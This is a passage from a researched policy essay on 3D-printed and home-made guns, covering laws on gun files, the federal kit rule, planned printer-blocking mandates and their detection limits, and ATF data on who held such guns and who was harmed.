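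EFF, a digital-rights group that opposed the law, reports that the original bill made the file offenses felonies and that lawmakers reduced them to misdemeanors. *N.Y. Penal Law Section 265.10*, as reproduced by Public.Law, creates two offenses. The first is knowingly giving "digital firearm manufacturing code" to anyone who doesn't hold both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license. It doesn't apply if the sender reasonably believes the recipient won't use the code illegally, or if both people are outside New York. The second is having the code with intent to make an illegal weapon, or to pass the code to someone in New York who doesn't hold both licenses or can't legally have a gun.

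EFF points out that the "reasonable belief" exception clearly applies only to the sending. Suppose a journalist emails a gun file to her editor. She can reasonably believe that the editor won't print it, so sending it is legal. But before sending it, she had the file and intended to give it to someone without the licenses, which could be a crime under the second offense. A prosecutor would be unlikely to charge her, but she would have to rely on the prosecutor's good sense. EFF thinks the law is unconstitutional and says Colorado dropped a similar proposal over free-speech concerns.

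Other countries, with no equivalent of the First Amendment, have gone further. New South Wales, in Australia, has banned possession of digital blueprints for printing or milling guns since 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Canada added a similar offense to its Criminal Code in December 2023, but prosecutors must show that the person wanted the file to make or traffic guns.

Britain has relied mainly on section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it a crime to have, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A government bill introduced in 2025 included a more specific offense of having a gun template in circumstances that suggest someone will use it in a serious crime.

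| Place | What is a crime | Purpose prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Giving a file to an unlicensed person in the state | None | 10 years |
| New York | Giving a file to a person without both licenses | None, but a reasonable belief that the recipient won't misuse it is an exception | 364 days |
| New York | Having a file | To make an illegal weapon, or to pass the file to certain people | 364 days |
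| New South Wales | Having a file | None | 14 years |
| Canada | Having or opening a file | To make or traffic guns | 10 years |
| Britain, section 58 | Having information useful to a terrorist | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defense | 15 years |

The known prosecutions mostly involve people who had attracted attention for something else. In an early Australian case, in 2017, Sydney police charged a man with having blueprints and also with making pistols without a license. British prosecutors have used section 58 against far-right extremists who had instructions for printed guns. New York's offenses are only a few months old.

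### Erasing, hiding and charging

No government has managed to erase a gun design that many people wanted. The Liberator files remained available after a federal demand and a Seattle judge's order. An obscure design may be easier to suppress, but if few people have copied it, it is also unlikely to have armed many.

Governments have done better at holding back files that weren't yet public. Defense Distributed posted no new files, including its milling files for rifle receivers, for more than three years after the State Department's letter. But this only delayed one publisher, and it required a rule that the government must approve technical writing before publication. Judge Jones thought the rule was worse than the problem it solved, and the Justice Department doubted it would survive in court.

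New Jersey's law has clearly made gun files harder to get from one well-known site, but it is much less clear that it made them harder to get overall. Screening by one publisher is more like Britain's block on The Pirate Bay alone than its later, more effective blocks on dozens of sites. People in New Jersey can look elsewhere for the files, and nobody seems to have measured how many give up instead.

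Casual searchers, such as a teenager who gets curious one evening, are probably the most likely to give up. Deterring them could be useful, since some of the people caught with printed guns are minors. To find out whether it helps, someone would have to compare police recoveries of printed guns in New Jersey with those in neighboring states, before and after 2018. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the ban on sharing files from that of the ban on printing guns, since New Jersey passed both at once.

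Possessing a gun file can still be charged as a crime when copies remain online, because the charge doesn't depend on removing them. It is most useful when police search a home and find a gun file, a printer and a box of barrels, but no finished gun. Without a file offense, they might have to wait until the person has made one. The charge adds little once there is a gun. In New York, making a ghost gun is already a class D felony punishable by up to seven years in prison, while having the file carries less than a year.

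Having the file is weak evidence of danger by itself. If 100,000 people download a design and 100 of them make the gun, a law against mere possession, like the one in New South Wales, criminalizes 999 people who would never have made a gun for every one who would. Canada's law and New York's possession offense avoid most of that by requiring proof of intent. But that proof usually has to come from messages, purchases or half-finished parts, and police need some other reason to look for those.

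## Does it work better to control the parts and the machines?

Anyone can copy a gun file for free, but gun parts and 3D printers are usually made and shipped by companies that regulators can find. The United States has regulated kits of gun parts on this basis since 2022. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that apply the same idea to printers, though neither law will affect sales for years.

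### The kit rule

A gun kit is a set of parts with the frame or receiver left slightly unfinished. Many sellers argued that these kits weren't firearms, so they sold them without a license, a background check or a serial number. Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit contained everything a buyer needed for a semi-automatic pistol and took about 20 minutes to finish with common tools, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

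Polymer80 made roughly nine in ten of the home-made guns whose maker police could identify between 2017 and 2021. Everytown found that police in 17 cities with records for all five years recovered no Polymer80 guns in 2017 and 757 in 2021. Nationally, police sent about 1,600 home-made guns to federal authorities for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

ATF's rule took effect on August 24, 2022, according to the Federalist Society. It treats a kit as a firearm if a buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and treats an unfinished frame or receiver the same way. ATF considers how much time, skill and equipment the job takes. Anyone in the business of selling these kits must have a license, run background checks and add serial numbers.

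People who can legally own a gun may still build one at home. The rule also applies only once an object is clearly recognizable as an unfinished gun part, so it doesn't cover a block of metal or a spool of printer plastic.

Kit makers and hobbyists sued. A Texas judge threw out the rule in 2023 and the Fifth Circuit largely agreed, but the Supreme Court let ATF enforce it during the appeal and upheld it 7–2 in March 2025. The challengers had argued that the law could never cover a kit, so the government needed only one clear example to win, and the Court found one in Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that people would still call a disassembled rifle a weapon. The statute also lists starter guns as firearms, though they need some work before they can fire a bullet, and finishing the Polymer80 kit takes no more work than that.

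The Court didn't decide which less complete kits count. A company could still try selling one that takes many hours to finish, and ATF would have to argue that it counts.

### Why Polymer80's guns became rarer

Police recovered 43% fewer Polymer80 guns in 2024 than in 2022, according to Everytown, which campaigned against the company. Everytown attributes the drop to a combination of lawsuits, regulation and local pressure. Los Angeles and Baltimore were among the cities that sued. Newsday reports that lawsuits and state bans put Polymer80 out of business in 2024.

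Police were also recovering fewer crime guns overall, so part of the drop would probably have happened anyway. If all recoveries had fallen by 10%, recoveries of Polymer80 guns would have fallen by about 37% relative to the rest, which is still a large drop.

It is harder to say how much the federal rule did. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) reports that recoveries of home-made guns in California peaked in late 2021 and early 2022, before the rule took effect, and that 23% fewer were recovered in 2023 than in 2021. The decline also seems to have begun before California passed a 2022 law that put unfinished frames under the same rules as complete guns. Lawsuits may have helped start the decline, and so may the end of the surge in gun violence that began in 2020.

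Meanwhile, the number of home-made guns that police nationwide submitted for tracing kept rising, reaching nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to a Justice Department report cited in an Associated Press story (Lieb, 2026). More than a year after the rule began, it had no visible effect on the national figures.

That evidence is not enough to conclude that the rule failed. Police were still learning to recognize these guns and send them in, which would raise the count even if the number on the street stayed the same. The rule also covers only new sales, not kits that people already own. Only about half of the crime guns that ATF traced between 2019 and 2023 had turned up within three years of their first sale, so guns from kits sold in 2021 should still have been turning up in 2024.

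Together, the measures against kits probably caused most of the 43% drop, but we can't tell from these figures how much each one contributed. Polymer80's closure probably explains little of the drop because it came so late in the period. A better test would compare, year by year, states with their own kit laws and states with only the federal rule.

### Did people switch to printing?

The rule restricted the frame, which a cheap 3D printer can make. Kit buyers who couldn't pass a background check could print one and still buy the other parts.

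In 20 cities with five years of data, police recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). The increase of 293 is small next to all the guns that police recover, but not next to the fall in Polymer80's guns. If the 17 cities that recovered 757 of those in 2021 had later seen a 43% drop, they would have recovered about 325 fewer. The two figures cover different cities and years, so the close match is partly luck, but printing could have replaced a large part of what the kit measures removed.

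Some of the growth in printing would have happened without the kit rule, because much better designs came out around 2020. In California, the total for home-made guns, including printed ones, was lower in 2023 than in 2021, so printed guns had not fully replaced kit guns there by 2023.

So far the result falls between what Cody Wilson would predict and what the complements view would. Restricting one part reduced its use for at least two years, while use of a substitute grew quickly from a low base. Newsday calls printed guns a "thornier problem" than kits because they don't come from the firearms industry, so there is no company like Polymer80 to sue.

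### The printer laws of 2026

New York's law, signed in May as part of the state budget, will ban the sale of any 3D printer that lacks technology to stop it from making gun parts. The ban also covers computer-controlled mills, according to the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026). The state has to convene a group of experts, who have a year to recommend standards. Officials then have nine months to write the rules, and the ban starts a year after that. If every step takes the full time allowed, the ban will start around the middle of 2029. If the experts conclude that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules unless the experts later decide that it is.

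Governor Newsom signed California's law on September 26. Earlier drafts would have required the state's Department of Justice to set standards by a fixed date, but legislative staff couldn't find any existing performance standard for blocking software and doubted that the department had the technical capacity to write one. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, the process starts only after ASTM International, a private standards organization, publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible. The department then has up to two years to publish its own requirements, and the sales ban starts a year later.

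Staff had heard that ASTM would publish a few months before September 2028. On that schedule the ban could start as late as 2031.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who must first find blocking feasible | A state working group | ASTM International |
| Likely start | 2029 or later | Between 2029 and 2031, if ASTM publishes in 2028 |
| If blocking isn't feasible | No rules until the group decides it is | The department can stop checking for a standard after July 1, 2029 |
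| Main exemption | Buyers with both a state gunsmith license and a federal firearms license | Printers used only to make props for entertainment |

In both states, people can keep the printers they already own. Selling an old one may become illegal in California, because the final text bans the sale of any printer without blocking. An earlier draft exempted private sales of older machines, but the final version lets the department decide on such exceptions. Legislators also dropped a provision that would have made it a crime to disable the blocking in order to make guns.

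### How a printer could recognize a gun part

A 3D design usually reaches the printer in two steps. The designer saves the object as a mesh, a file that describes its surface as many small triangles. A program called a slicer then cuts the mesh into layers and writes out the printer's movements. Software could check the job at either step. An early version of the California bill allowed a printer to check the movements itself, or to accept jobs only from one approved program that had already checked the mesh.

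The check compares the job with a library of known gun parts. New York's law lets the state build that library itself, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers under safeguards. (A state that now punishes people for passing on gun files could end up with one of the larger collections of them.)

The simplest comparison uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, but even a trivial change to one produces a different hash. *SAMS* (Roscoe, Hovany and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking 3D files for tampering, warns that a small change could therefore get past a hash check, and that several such changes could also fool AI systems.

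Matching by shape is harder to evade. The software measures an object's features, such as its dimensions, holes and proportions, scores how closely it resembles each part in the library, and refuses any job that scores above a threshold. If the threshold is low, the printer will refuse harmless objects that look like gun parts, such as a length of pipe. Rory Mir of EFF gives the example of an S-shaped wall hook, which can resemble a conversion device. If the threshold is high, a modified gun part will get through.

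Early results on detecting printed guns were weaker than they looked. *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) turned printer instructions into images and trained a program to sort them into ten classes, including pistols, toy guns and cups. The program's accuracy reached 93.6%. But the images showed only 22 objects from many angles, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing. The program was therefore tested mostly on objects it had been trained on, which tells us little about how it would handle a new gun. A version that used images of the object taking shape, like those a camera inside the printer might capture, reached 78.4%.

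A more recent paper, *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested filters on a wider range of objects. The filters were meant to stop AI systems that turn a photograph into a 3D shape from producing things like gun receivers and knuckle dusters. Each kind of filter had serious weaknesses on its own. Together, they let through less than 1% of the harmful shapes but wrongly blocked 11% of the harmless ones.

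Those rates would cause trouble on ordinary printers, where gun parts are rare. Suppose 100 of every million print jobs are gun parts. The filter would stop 99 of them, along with about 110,000 harmless objects. Liu and colleagues included deliberate look-alikes in their test, so the false-alarm rate for everyday printing should be much lower. But even at 0.1%, the filter would stop about ten harmless jobs for every gun part.

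A library also can't contain a design that nobody has seen. The AI systems in the study could often recover the outward shape of a dangerous object from a single photograph, though the study doesn't claim that every result would work as printed.

### The arguments over the mandate

Supporters want to stop guns from being made in the first place. Samuel Levy of Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, told Lieb that printing is the "new frontier" for home-made guns, and gun-safety advocates say it gives children and convicted felons a way around background checks. Eleven states already generally prohibit printed guns, but police usually learn about one only after somebody has made it, as the California Police Chiefs Association told legislators. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, says the technology is mature and ready for this use, though Physna would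 presumably gain customers from a mandate.

Everytown's *Leading the Way* defends the final California law as a way to set safeguards for future sales with little disruption to legitimate printing. That is true of the law as it stands, mostly because the law requires so little before ASTM acts.

EFF's main objection is that the software won't work as advertised, and that people who want to print guns can build their own printers from widely available equipment. It argues that the burden would fall on everyone else. EFF expects the legal risk to make some New York shops stop stocking printers, which would hurt rural customers most, and says that people selling used printers could also be liable. Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* reports similar objections from the electronics company Adafruit on behalf of schools, libraries, hospitals and small businesses.

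Privacy may be the more serious objection. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told California legislators that printers lack the computing power to compare each job with a large library, so the check would have to happen on the manufacturer's servers. The manufacturer could then see everything its customers print, and a government could later add other things to the library. Printers may soon be powerful enough to run the check themselves, and a standard could require it to run on the owner's computer, but neither law requires that.

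Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, says his association supports the legislation in both states, but he also says "it's not going to work". Opponents in California included the American Civil Liberties Union's state affiliate and the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm.

Blocking popular gun files would stop some beginners who download one and press a button, though the critics are probably right that a determined gun maker will get around the blocking. Similarly, blocking 53 piracy sites at once in Britain discouraged people from looking for others. Many of the British users then paid for a legal streaming service, but a 16-year-old can't legally buy a handgun, so some of the people who are blocked will look for an older printer or an illegal seller.

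People already own millions of printers without the blocking technology, and they will buy more for several years before either mandate starts. So even if the technology works perfectly, it would probably have little effect before the mid-2030s.

### What companies have done voluntarily

On March 27, 2025, the day after the Supreme Court's decision on gun kits, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, wrote to Creality, a Chinese maker of 3D printers, and to other 3D-printing companies. He asked Creality to install existing software that detects the shapes of common gun parts, remove gun files from its cloud service and ban weapons in its terms of use (Davenport 2025, *Manhattan DA calls on 3D printing companies*). He later made requests to Bambu Lab, another large manufacturer.

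The clearest response came from Thingiverse, one of the largest sites for sharing 3D designs. ABC News (2025) reported that investigators had found hundreds of weapon files there, although the site's terms already banned them. Thingiverse admitted that its moderators couldn't keep up with the volume, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Platform tightens controls amid regulatory pressure over 3D printed firearm files*. It now uses automated tools to screen uploads before they appear.

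*The Register*, quoted in Slashdot's *Leading 3D Printing Site Bans Firearm Files*, thought the ban was unlikely to slow the spread of printed weapons because many other sites offer the designs. A study by Liu and colleagues gives some support to that view. They searched Thingiverse and two other large sites, Cults and MakerWorld, for 83 objects that some countries restrict by law, including gun parts, lock-picking keys and fake card readers. They found something broadly similar for 71 of them and an exact match for 35. Cults blocked searches for some gun brands, such as Glock, but not for others.

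Their figures combine all three sites and all kinds of object, so they can't show whether Thingiverse's own screening works. They do show that a person who can't find a design on one big site has a fair chance of finding something similar on another. The commercial services that turn photographs into shapes did even less, and only three of the researchers' requests to them (0.28%) triggered a warning.

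### When a chokepoint holds

A rule on a part or machine works best when few companies supply it, it has few uses besides the harmful one, and people can't easily replace it. Kits met the first two conditions unusually well. One company made most of them, and almost everyone who bought one wanted a gun, so the rule could reach nearly all the guns made this way without inconveniencing anyone else. A hobbyist with a clean record could still buy a kit. Printers are close to the opposite, since nearly everything people print is harmless.

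| Complement | Suppliers | Harmless uses | What people can use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun kits | One dominant company until 2024 | Legal gun building | A printed or milled frame |
| 3D printers | Several large makers, plus home-built machines | Nearly all of them | An older or home-built printer |
| Design-sharing sites | A few large ones and many small ones | Nearly all of them | Another site |
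| Barrels and other metal gun parts | Gun-parts companies | Legal gun repair and building | Ordinary hardware and weeks of work |

The number of suppliers matters because the authorities have to find and pressure each one. About half of the printers that Schaufelbühl and colleagues identified in gun cases belonged to a single product line, which is more concentrated than one might expect. If a few large manufacturers installed good blocking software, they could cover many of the printers people use to make guns, without any state law. The most advanced AI chips have even fewer makers.

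How long the effect lasts depends on what substitutes are available. Polymer80's guns became rarer after the 2022 rule, but by then a printer costing a few hundred dollars could make a good frame. If the rule had come in 2014, when printed guns were poor and printers scarce, people would have had fewer ways around it.

Barrels may be the better target now. Almost nobody buys a loose barrel for anything except a gun, and a rule on barrels wouldn't require anyone to scan people's print jobs. California already requires sellers to check a buyer's age before selling a barrel separately. Germany and Switzerland regulate barrels more strictly, though the FGC-9 offers a slow way around such rules. A rule like theirs in the United States would burden legal owners who want to replace a worn barrel, but it would also make the job much harder for people who print guns.

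## Who was harmed by home-made guns, and was the harm spread out or concentrated?

Whether controlling kits, printers or barrels is worthwhile depends on how much harm home-made guns do, and to whom. The United States has by far the most data, but nearly all of it describes the guns police found, not the victims.

### Counting the guns

When American police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it by following the serial number through makers' and dealers' records to the first buyer. Home-made guns usually have no serial number, but ATF asks police to report them anyway so that it can count them. The totals below, from ATF's *Privately Made Firearms*, include conversion devices because federal law treats each one as a machine gun even if it isn't attached to a gun.

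| Year | Home-made guns and devices reported | Conversion devices among them | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | no figure | |
| 2018 | 2,648 | no figure | |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Reports of home-made guns rose 17-fold in six years, but police were also tracing more guns overall. ATF received 654,064 trace requests in 2023. According to the Justice Department, that was 52% more than in 2017, which implies about 430,000 that year. Home-made guns therefore rose from roughly 0.4% of requests to 4.2%.

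*ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces* (Weingarten 2025), written for a gun-rights group, puts the 2023 share at 5.4%, probably because it leaves out requests about guns found abroad. It puts the share for the whole period at 3.2%, while Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* gives 4%. The two groups campaign on opposite sides, but their estimates for the whole period are less than a percentage point apart.

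The best yearly counts of printed guns come from Everytown, which collected them from police in 20 cities. Police there recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Even if those cities recovered only half of the roughly 70,000 guns a year in Everytown's wider data set, printed guns made up under 1% of their 2024 total.

New York is well above that. Police there recovered 33 printed guns in 2023 and 123 in 2024, according to NPR's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. In 2026 they had seized more than 3,200 guns of all kinds by August 10, according to Kriegstein's *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (2026), or a little over 5,000 a year at that rate. The 2024 count of printed guns would be about 2% of that annual total.

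Nick Suplina of Everytown told Newsday that the growth of printed guns looks "very familiar" from the early years of kit guns. Printed guns grew tenfold in four years, from 32 to 325, and ATF's count of all home-made guns grew at a similar rate, twelvefold between 2017 and 2021. But ATF's count started 50 times as high, and it's much easier to grow tenfold from 32 than to do it again from 325 in the next four years.

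### What a recovery means

ATF attributes the rise partly to police learning to recognize these guns and report them. Wintemute (2021), in *Ghost guns*, cites an ATF estimate that police recovered more than 10,000 home-made guns in 2019, when they reported only 5,926. Even if police were reporting every one by 2023, which ATF doubts, recoveries would still have roughly doubled in four years, not counting conversion devices. Reports rose 4.6-fold over the same period, so better reporting could explain about half of the apparent growth, but not all of it.

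Local records show the same gap. *Ghost guns and crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024) uses the property databases of the Los Angeles and San Diego police, which list every gun that officers bring in. Los Angeles police recovered 2,450 home-made guns in connection with crimes in 22 months, while ATF recorded only 2,602 traces for the city over five years.

Police also recover many guns that nobody has fired. About 63% of the home-made guns and devices in ATF's count fall under three vague headings: possession of a weapon, a weapon offense, or a "firearm under investigation". ATF links 1,692 of them to homicides or attempted homicides and 4,106 to other violent crimes, which together make 6% of the total. (The headings depend on whoever filled in the form. Seven of the guns are down as treason cases.)

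*How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story* (Asher, 2026) reports that nearly 10% of all traced guns come from violent crimes. For killings alone, Weingarten finds 15 homicides per 1,000 traced home-made guns and 31 per 1,000 traced factory guns. He takes this as evidence that home-made guns are less of a problem than people think.

That may be right, but there are other explanations. A raid on one workshop can add dozens of unused guns to the count. And a detective has less reason to ask ATF to trace a murder weapon with no serial number, because the trace won't identify a buyer. De Biasi and colleagues, who didn't depend on traces, found that 15% of the home-made guns in the two cities they studied were connected to a violent offense. For one group of rifles in Los Angeles the share was 25%, though that was only 19 guns out of 75.

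### A small part for a factory gun

Conversion devices should be counted separately from printed pistols. Printing a pistol adds one more pistol, but a conversion device turns a pistol bought in a shop into a machine gun.

ATF's total rose slightly in 2023, after the 2022 kit rule, but without the devices it fell by about 11%. That is what one would expect if the rule and the lawsuits against kit makers were starting to work. The 11% is rough because ATF's yearly counts add up to 8,740 devices for 2022 and 2023, while its breakdown by type of weapon shows only 6,296 machine guns, machine-gun parts and devices combined. Subtracting the smaller number instead, split between the two years in the same proportion, gives a fall of about 7%.

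The devices also turn up in different places from home-made guns.

| State | Share of home-made guns and devices, 2017–2023 | Share of conversion devices, 2019–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 45% | 3% |
| Florida | 4% | 18% |
| Texas | 4% | 9% |
| North Dakota | 1% | 9% |

California has strict gun laws, so people there have more reason to make a gun. A conversion device is useful only to someone who already has a semi-automatic gun, and those are easier to buy in Florida and Texas. North Dakota has fewer than a million people and reported 980 devices, probably from one or two very large seizures. A single seizure that large could noticeably change the national total in any of these years.

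Judging by the counts, this cheap part has probably done more harm than whole printed guns. Everytown found more than 1,100 of these devices for Glock pistols in 28 cities in 2024, or about 40 per city, compared with about 16 printed guns per city in its other group of 20 cities. In 17 cities with five years of data, recoveries of the Glock devices had risen sevenfold since 2020.

Each conversion device may also add more harm than each printed pistol, because someone who can't print a pistol can often buy or steal one. US law tightly restricts automatic guns, so someone who can't get a conversion device has few other ways to fire automatically. In April 2022, several gunmen opened fire in downtown Sacramento, killing six people and wounding twelve. Police found a stolen handgun there that had been converted to fire automatically. Because several people were shooting, it is hard to say how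 many of the victims that gun hit, or how many would have lived if it had fired one shot at a time.

The published designs account for only part of this. Until ATF improved its reporting system in August 2024, police had no good way to tell ATF whether a device was printed, so the national figures mix printed devices with metal ones. The two problems also increasingly overlap. *Tracking Criminal Cases Involving 3D Printed Guns Worldwide*, a column on the trade site 3DPrint.com, describes a 2024 case in New York State where investigators found about 59 rifle receivers modified for automatic fire, many of them apparently printed.

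### Who had the guns

Police recover very few home-made guns. *Privately made firearm in the US* (Fletcher, Azrael and Miller, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey of a representative sample of American adults. Of the 4,059 gun owners who answered, 138 had at least one home-made gun. That scales up to 2.9 million people with about 10.1 million home-made guns, 16% of them 3D-printed.

Police reported about 21,700 home-made guns in 2023, excluding conversion devices, or roughly one for every 470 of the estimated 10.1 million that people own. If Americans own about 400 million guns, a commonly used round number, the rate for factory guns is nearer one in 800. A home-made gun may therefore be nearly twice as likely as a factory gun to end up with the police. But the 10.1 million estimate rests on only 138 owners, whose average was between 1.8 and 5.2 guns each. At the top of that range, the difference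 disappears.

The typical owner of a home-made gun looks like a hobbyist. More than half had at least six guns, and 30% had served in the armed forces, compared with 16% of other gun owners. About half of their home-made guns had serial numbers, and about half were long guns, so many were probably ordinary rifles the owner had assembled from parts. An online survey of adults misses teenagers and probably most criminals.

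Some of the people police catch with home-made guns couldn't have legally bought a gun. About 10% of the items in ATF's count come from cases of a felon possessing a firearm. Minors are a small but growing group. In cases where police recorded the possessor's age, 3.8% were 17 or under in 2017–2021 and 6.0% in 2022–2023. Printed guns seem to attract more minors, judging by the New York police figure of over 20%.

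People who hold conversion devices are older than their reputation suggests. Only 2.6% were minors and 47% were 35 or over, perhaps because the count includes dealers with large stocks.

ATF has also looked at the people who sell home-made guns. Between 2017 and 2021 it opened 316 trafficking investigations involving them, about 3% of its trafficking cases. It knew the background of 383 of the suspects:

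- 32% were convicted felons
- 29% had no known criminal activity
- 19% had been arrested before but had no conviction that barred them from owning guns
- 19% were gang members or associates

So almost half of these suspects could probably have passed a background check. Checks on kit buyers would stop a felon from buying a kit directly, but they would not stop a seller with a clean record from making guns for him.

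Many sellers work on a small scale. In Wisconsin, a convicted felon printed guns in his basement and traded them for methamphetamine. One of his pistols had so little metal that an airport detector didn't register it. ATF describes this as its first documented seizure of such a gun. Some sellers are more organized. Near Chicago, a grand jury indicted five people over conversion devices that investigators connect to the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, and agents seized 73 guns (ATF, 2026).

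Extremists are the smallest of these groups and the one that worries researchers most. Wintemute, a physician who studies gun violence, pointed out in 2021 that a person with a $2,100 desktop mill could secretly arm a militia. The closest case in ATF's account, in Ohio, involved about a dozen guns. Police looking into white-nationalist posts by current and former National Guard members found two men making guns. One had sold at least six receivers and four finished guns. The other had a conversion device and a completed bomb, and got almost six years in prison.

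No public data set links each shooting with a home-made gun to the person who fired it, so nobody can say whether a few people did most of the shooting. Offenders are clearly a tiny minority of owners, but they include felons, teenagers and people with clean records, so no single rule would cover all of them.

### Who was hurt

ATF's tables describe the gun and the person who had it, not the victim, and De Biasi and colleagues also used gun records. We know roughly where the harm occurred and what kind of crime it involved, but not the victims' age, sex or race. American gun homicide most affects young men in a small number of neighborhoods. There is no obvious reason to expect home-made guns to be different, though nobody seems to have checked.

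California, with about an eighth of the country's population, accounted for 55% of the reports in 2017–2021. In Oakland, according to a study that De Biasi and colleagues cite, home-made guns rose from about 1% of recovered crime guns in 2017 to 24% in 2021. In nearby Hayward, they rose from under 1% in 2015 to 19%. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, a peer-reviewed study, puts the statewide share at about 20% in 2021, but warns that some of the growth may come from police enforcing a 2019 law that required owners to register these guns.

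Since then the problem has spread out. California's yearly number of reports more than doubled, but its share fell to 39% in 2022–2023 because reports from the rest of the country rose almost fivefold.

Within California, violence involving home-made guns wasn't proportional to violent crime overall. Los Angeles had nearly twice as much violent crime per resident as San Diego in 2020 and 2021, but police connected a home-made gun to a violent offense about five times a year per 100,000 residents in Los Angeles and four times in San Diego. Part of this small difference may be due to policing, since Los Angeles officers made almost four times as many traffic stops.

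Some victims killed themselves or were attacked by someone they knew. ATF's count includes 203 suicides and 287 armed assaults on family members. It also includes 91 entries for killing a police officer with a gun, but these are unlikely to represent 91 dead officers, because several guns from one investigation can be recorded under the same heading.

### One killing in Manhattan

In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, on a street in Manhattan. According to CBS News, prosecutors say the suspect, Luigi Mangione, used a home-made gun with a 3D-printed silencer. Mangione has since become a folk hero to some people in the 3D2A movement.

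This is probably the best-known killing with a home-made gun in the United States, and it killed one person. ATF's figures for 2022 and 2023 include about 390 home-made guns a year from completed homicides. Its two examples of violent crimes with kit guns, both from September 2018, are a mass shooting at a Wisconsin workplace and an attack on a border agent in San Diego. Each of these cases is at most a small part of the harm on record, which consists of hundreds of separate shootings a year, most of which never make the national news.

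The Manhattan killing had influence out of proportion to its death toll because of who the victim was. An untraceable gun might appeal especially to someone planning an assassination, but in this case the missing serial number didn't keep the police from finding a suspect.

Printed silencers may matter more than printed guns because they avoid a stricter rule. Federal law requires owners to register silencers, as it does automatic weapons. But ATF counted only 569 home-made silencers in seven years.

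### How much of the harm was new?

A death from a home-made gun adds to the total only if the killer would otherwise have had no gun, or a less deadly one. The Oakland figures don't show whether this was the case. Suppose a city recovers 1,000 crime guns one year, 10 of them home-made, and a few years later 24% are home-made. If criminals simply switched from factory guns, the city still recovers 1,000 guns, 240 of them home-made. If the home-made guns were all extra, it recovers the same 990 factory guns and about 313 home-made ones. The share is 24% in both cases, but in the second the city recovers about 303 more guns.

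Oakland's rise in total recoveries is hard to interpret because it came during the surge in gun violence and gun buying that began in 2020, which pushed up the numbers everywhere. Later years are more useful. Everytown acknowledges that printed guns and conversion devices were still increasing in 2024 while gun homicides and total recoveries fell. Asher finds that traces fell slightly in both 2024 and 2025. Home-made guns therefore can't have been driving the overall trend, although homicides might have fallen faster without them.

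Most people who want a gun for a crime have other ways to get one. De Biasi and colleagues list the traditional sources as theft, straw purchases (where someone with a clean record buys the gun for someone else) and, most often, friends, relatives and street sellers. The Justice Department counts nearly 1.1 million guns reported stolen between 2019 and 2023, or about 220,000 a year. That is ten times the number of home-made guns that police reported in 2023. For an adult with the right contacts, a home-made gun probably replaced another gun most of the time.

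A home-made gun is less likely to have replaced another gun where other guns are scarce. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center told NPR that printed guns are growing fastest in the places with the strongest gun laws. They may also matter more to a 16-year-old who learns from online videos and doesn't know anyone who sells guns. In New York, printed guns seem to have replaced only some of the kit guns that disappeared after the lawsuits and new laws. Police there seized 304 home-made guns between January 1 and August 10, 2024, and 199 in the same period of 2026, even though they were finding more printed ones.

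If a tenth of the roughly 390 killings a year would not have happened without a home-made gun, the added toll is about 40 deaths a year, and if half would not have happened, it is nearly 200. I don't know of any study that shows which estimate is closer, and the 390 is too low because of underreporting. I guess that the true toll is closer to 40, at least for the country as a whole.

Even a home-made gun that only replaces another gun does some harm, because police lose a lead. ATF now finds the source of more than 80% of the guns it traces. In the imaginary city, a complete switch would leave police with 230 more guns with no recorded buyer, about 185 of which they could otherwise have traced to a source. The first buyer often isn't the shooter, but the name can lead to a trafficker who has supplied dozens of people.

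Outside the United States, where other guns are often scarcer, there is very little evidence on injuries from home-made guns. The 3DPrint.com column describes Australian police seizing 21 home-made printed guns in Western Australia and finding others with organized crime groups and young people. In New Zealand, police found a loaded printed pistol during an unrelated search, and its maker was jailed for 26 months, the first person in the country to go to prison for printing guns. These records mostly describe guns that police seized before anyone fired them at a person.

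## When does wide access help attackers more than defenders?

Wide access can give attackers and defenders the same tools without leaving them even. Some of the people shot with home-made guns could have downloaded the same files and armed themselves. Supporters of open AI models similarly argue that the people who repair a program can search it for flaws with the same model that attackers use. Scholars of war have been trying since the 1970s to work out which side gains when both have the same technology.

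### From forts to software

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that whether a country can make itself safer without making its neighbors less safe depends largely on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. If defending is easier, a country can build forts without threatening anyone. If attacking is easier, the army that protects one country threatens the next, and each has a reason to strike first. Jervis also thought that a strong defense makes countries more equal, because a small one can then hold off a large one. Orwell had instead credited cheap weapons with making power more equal.

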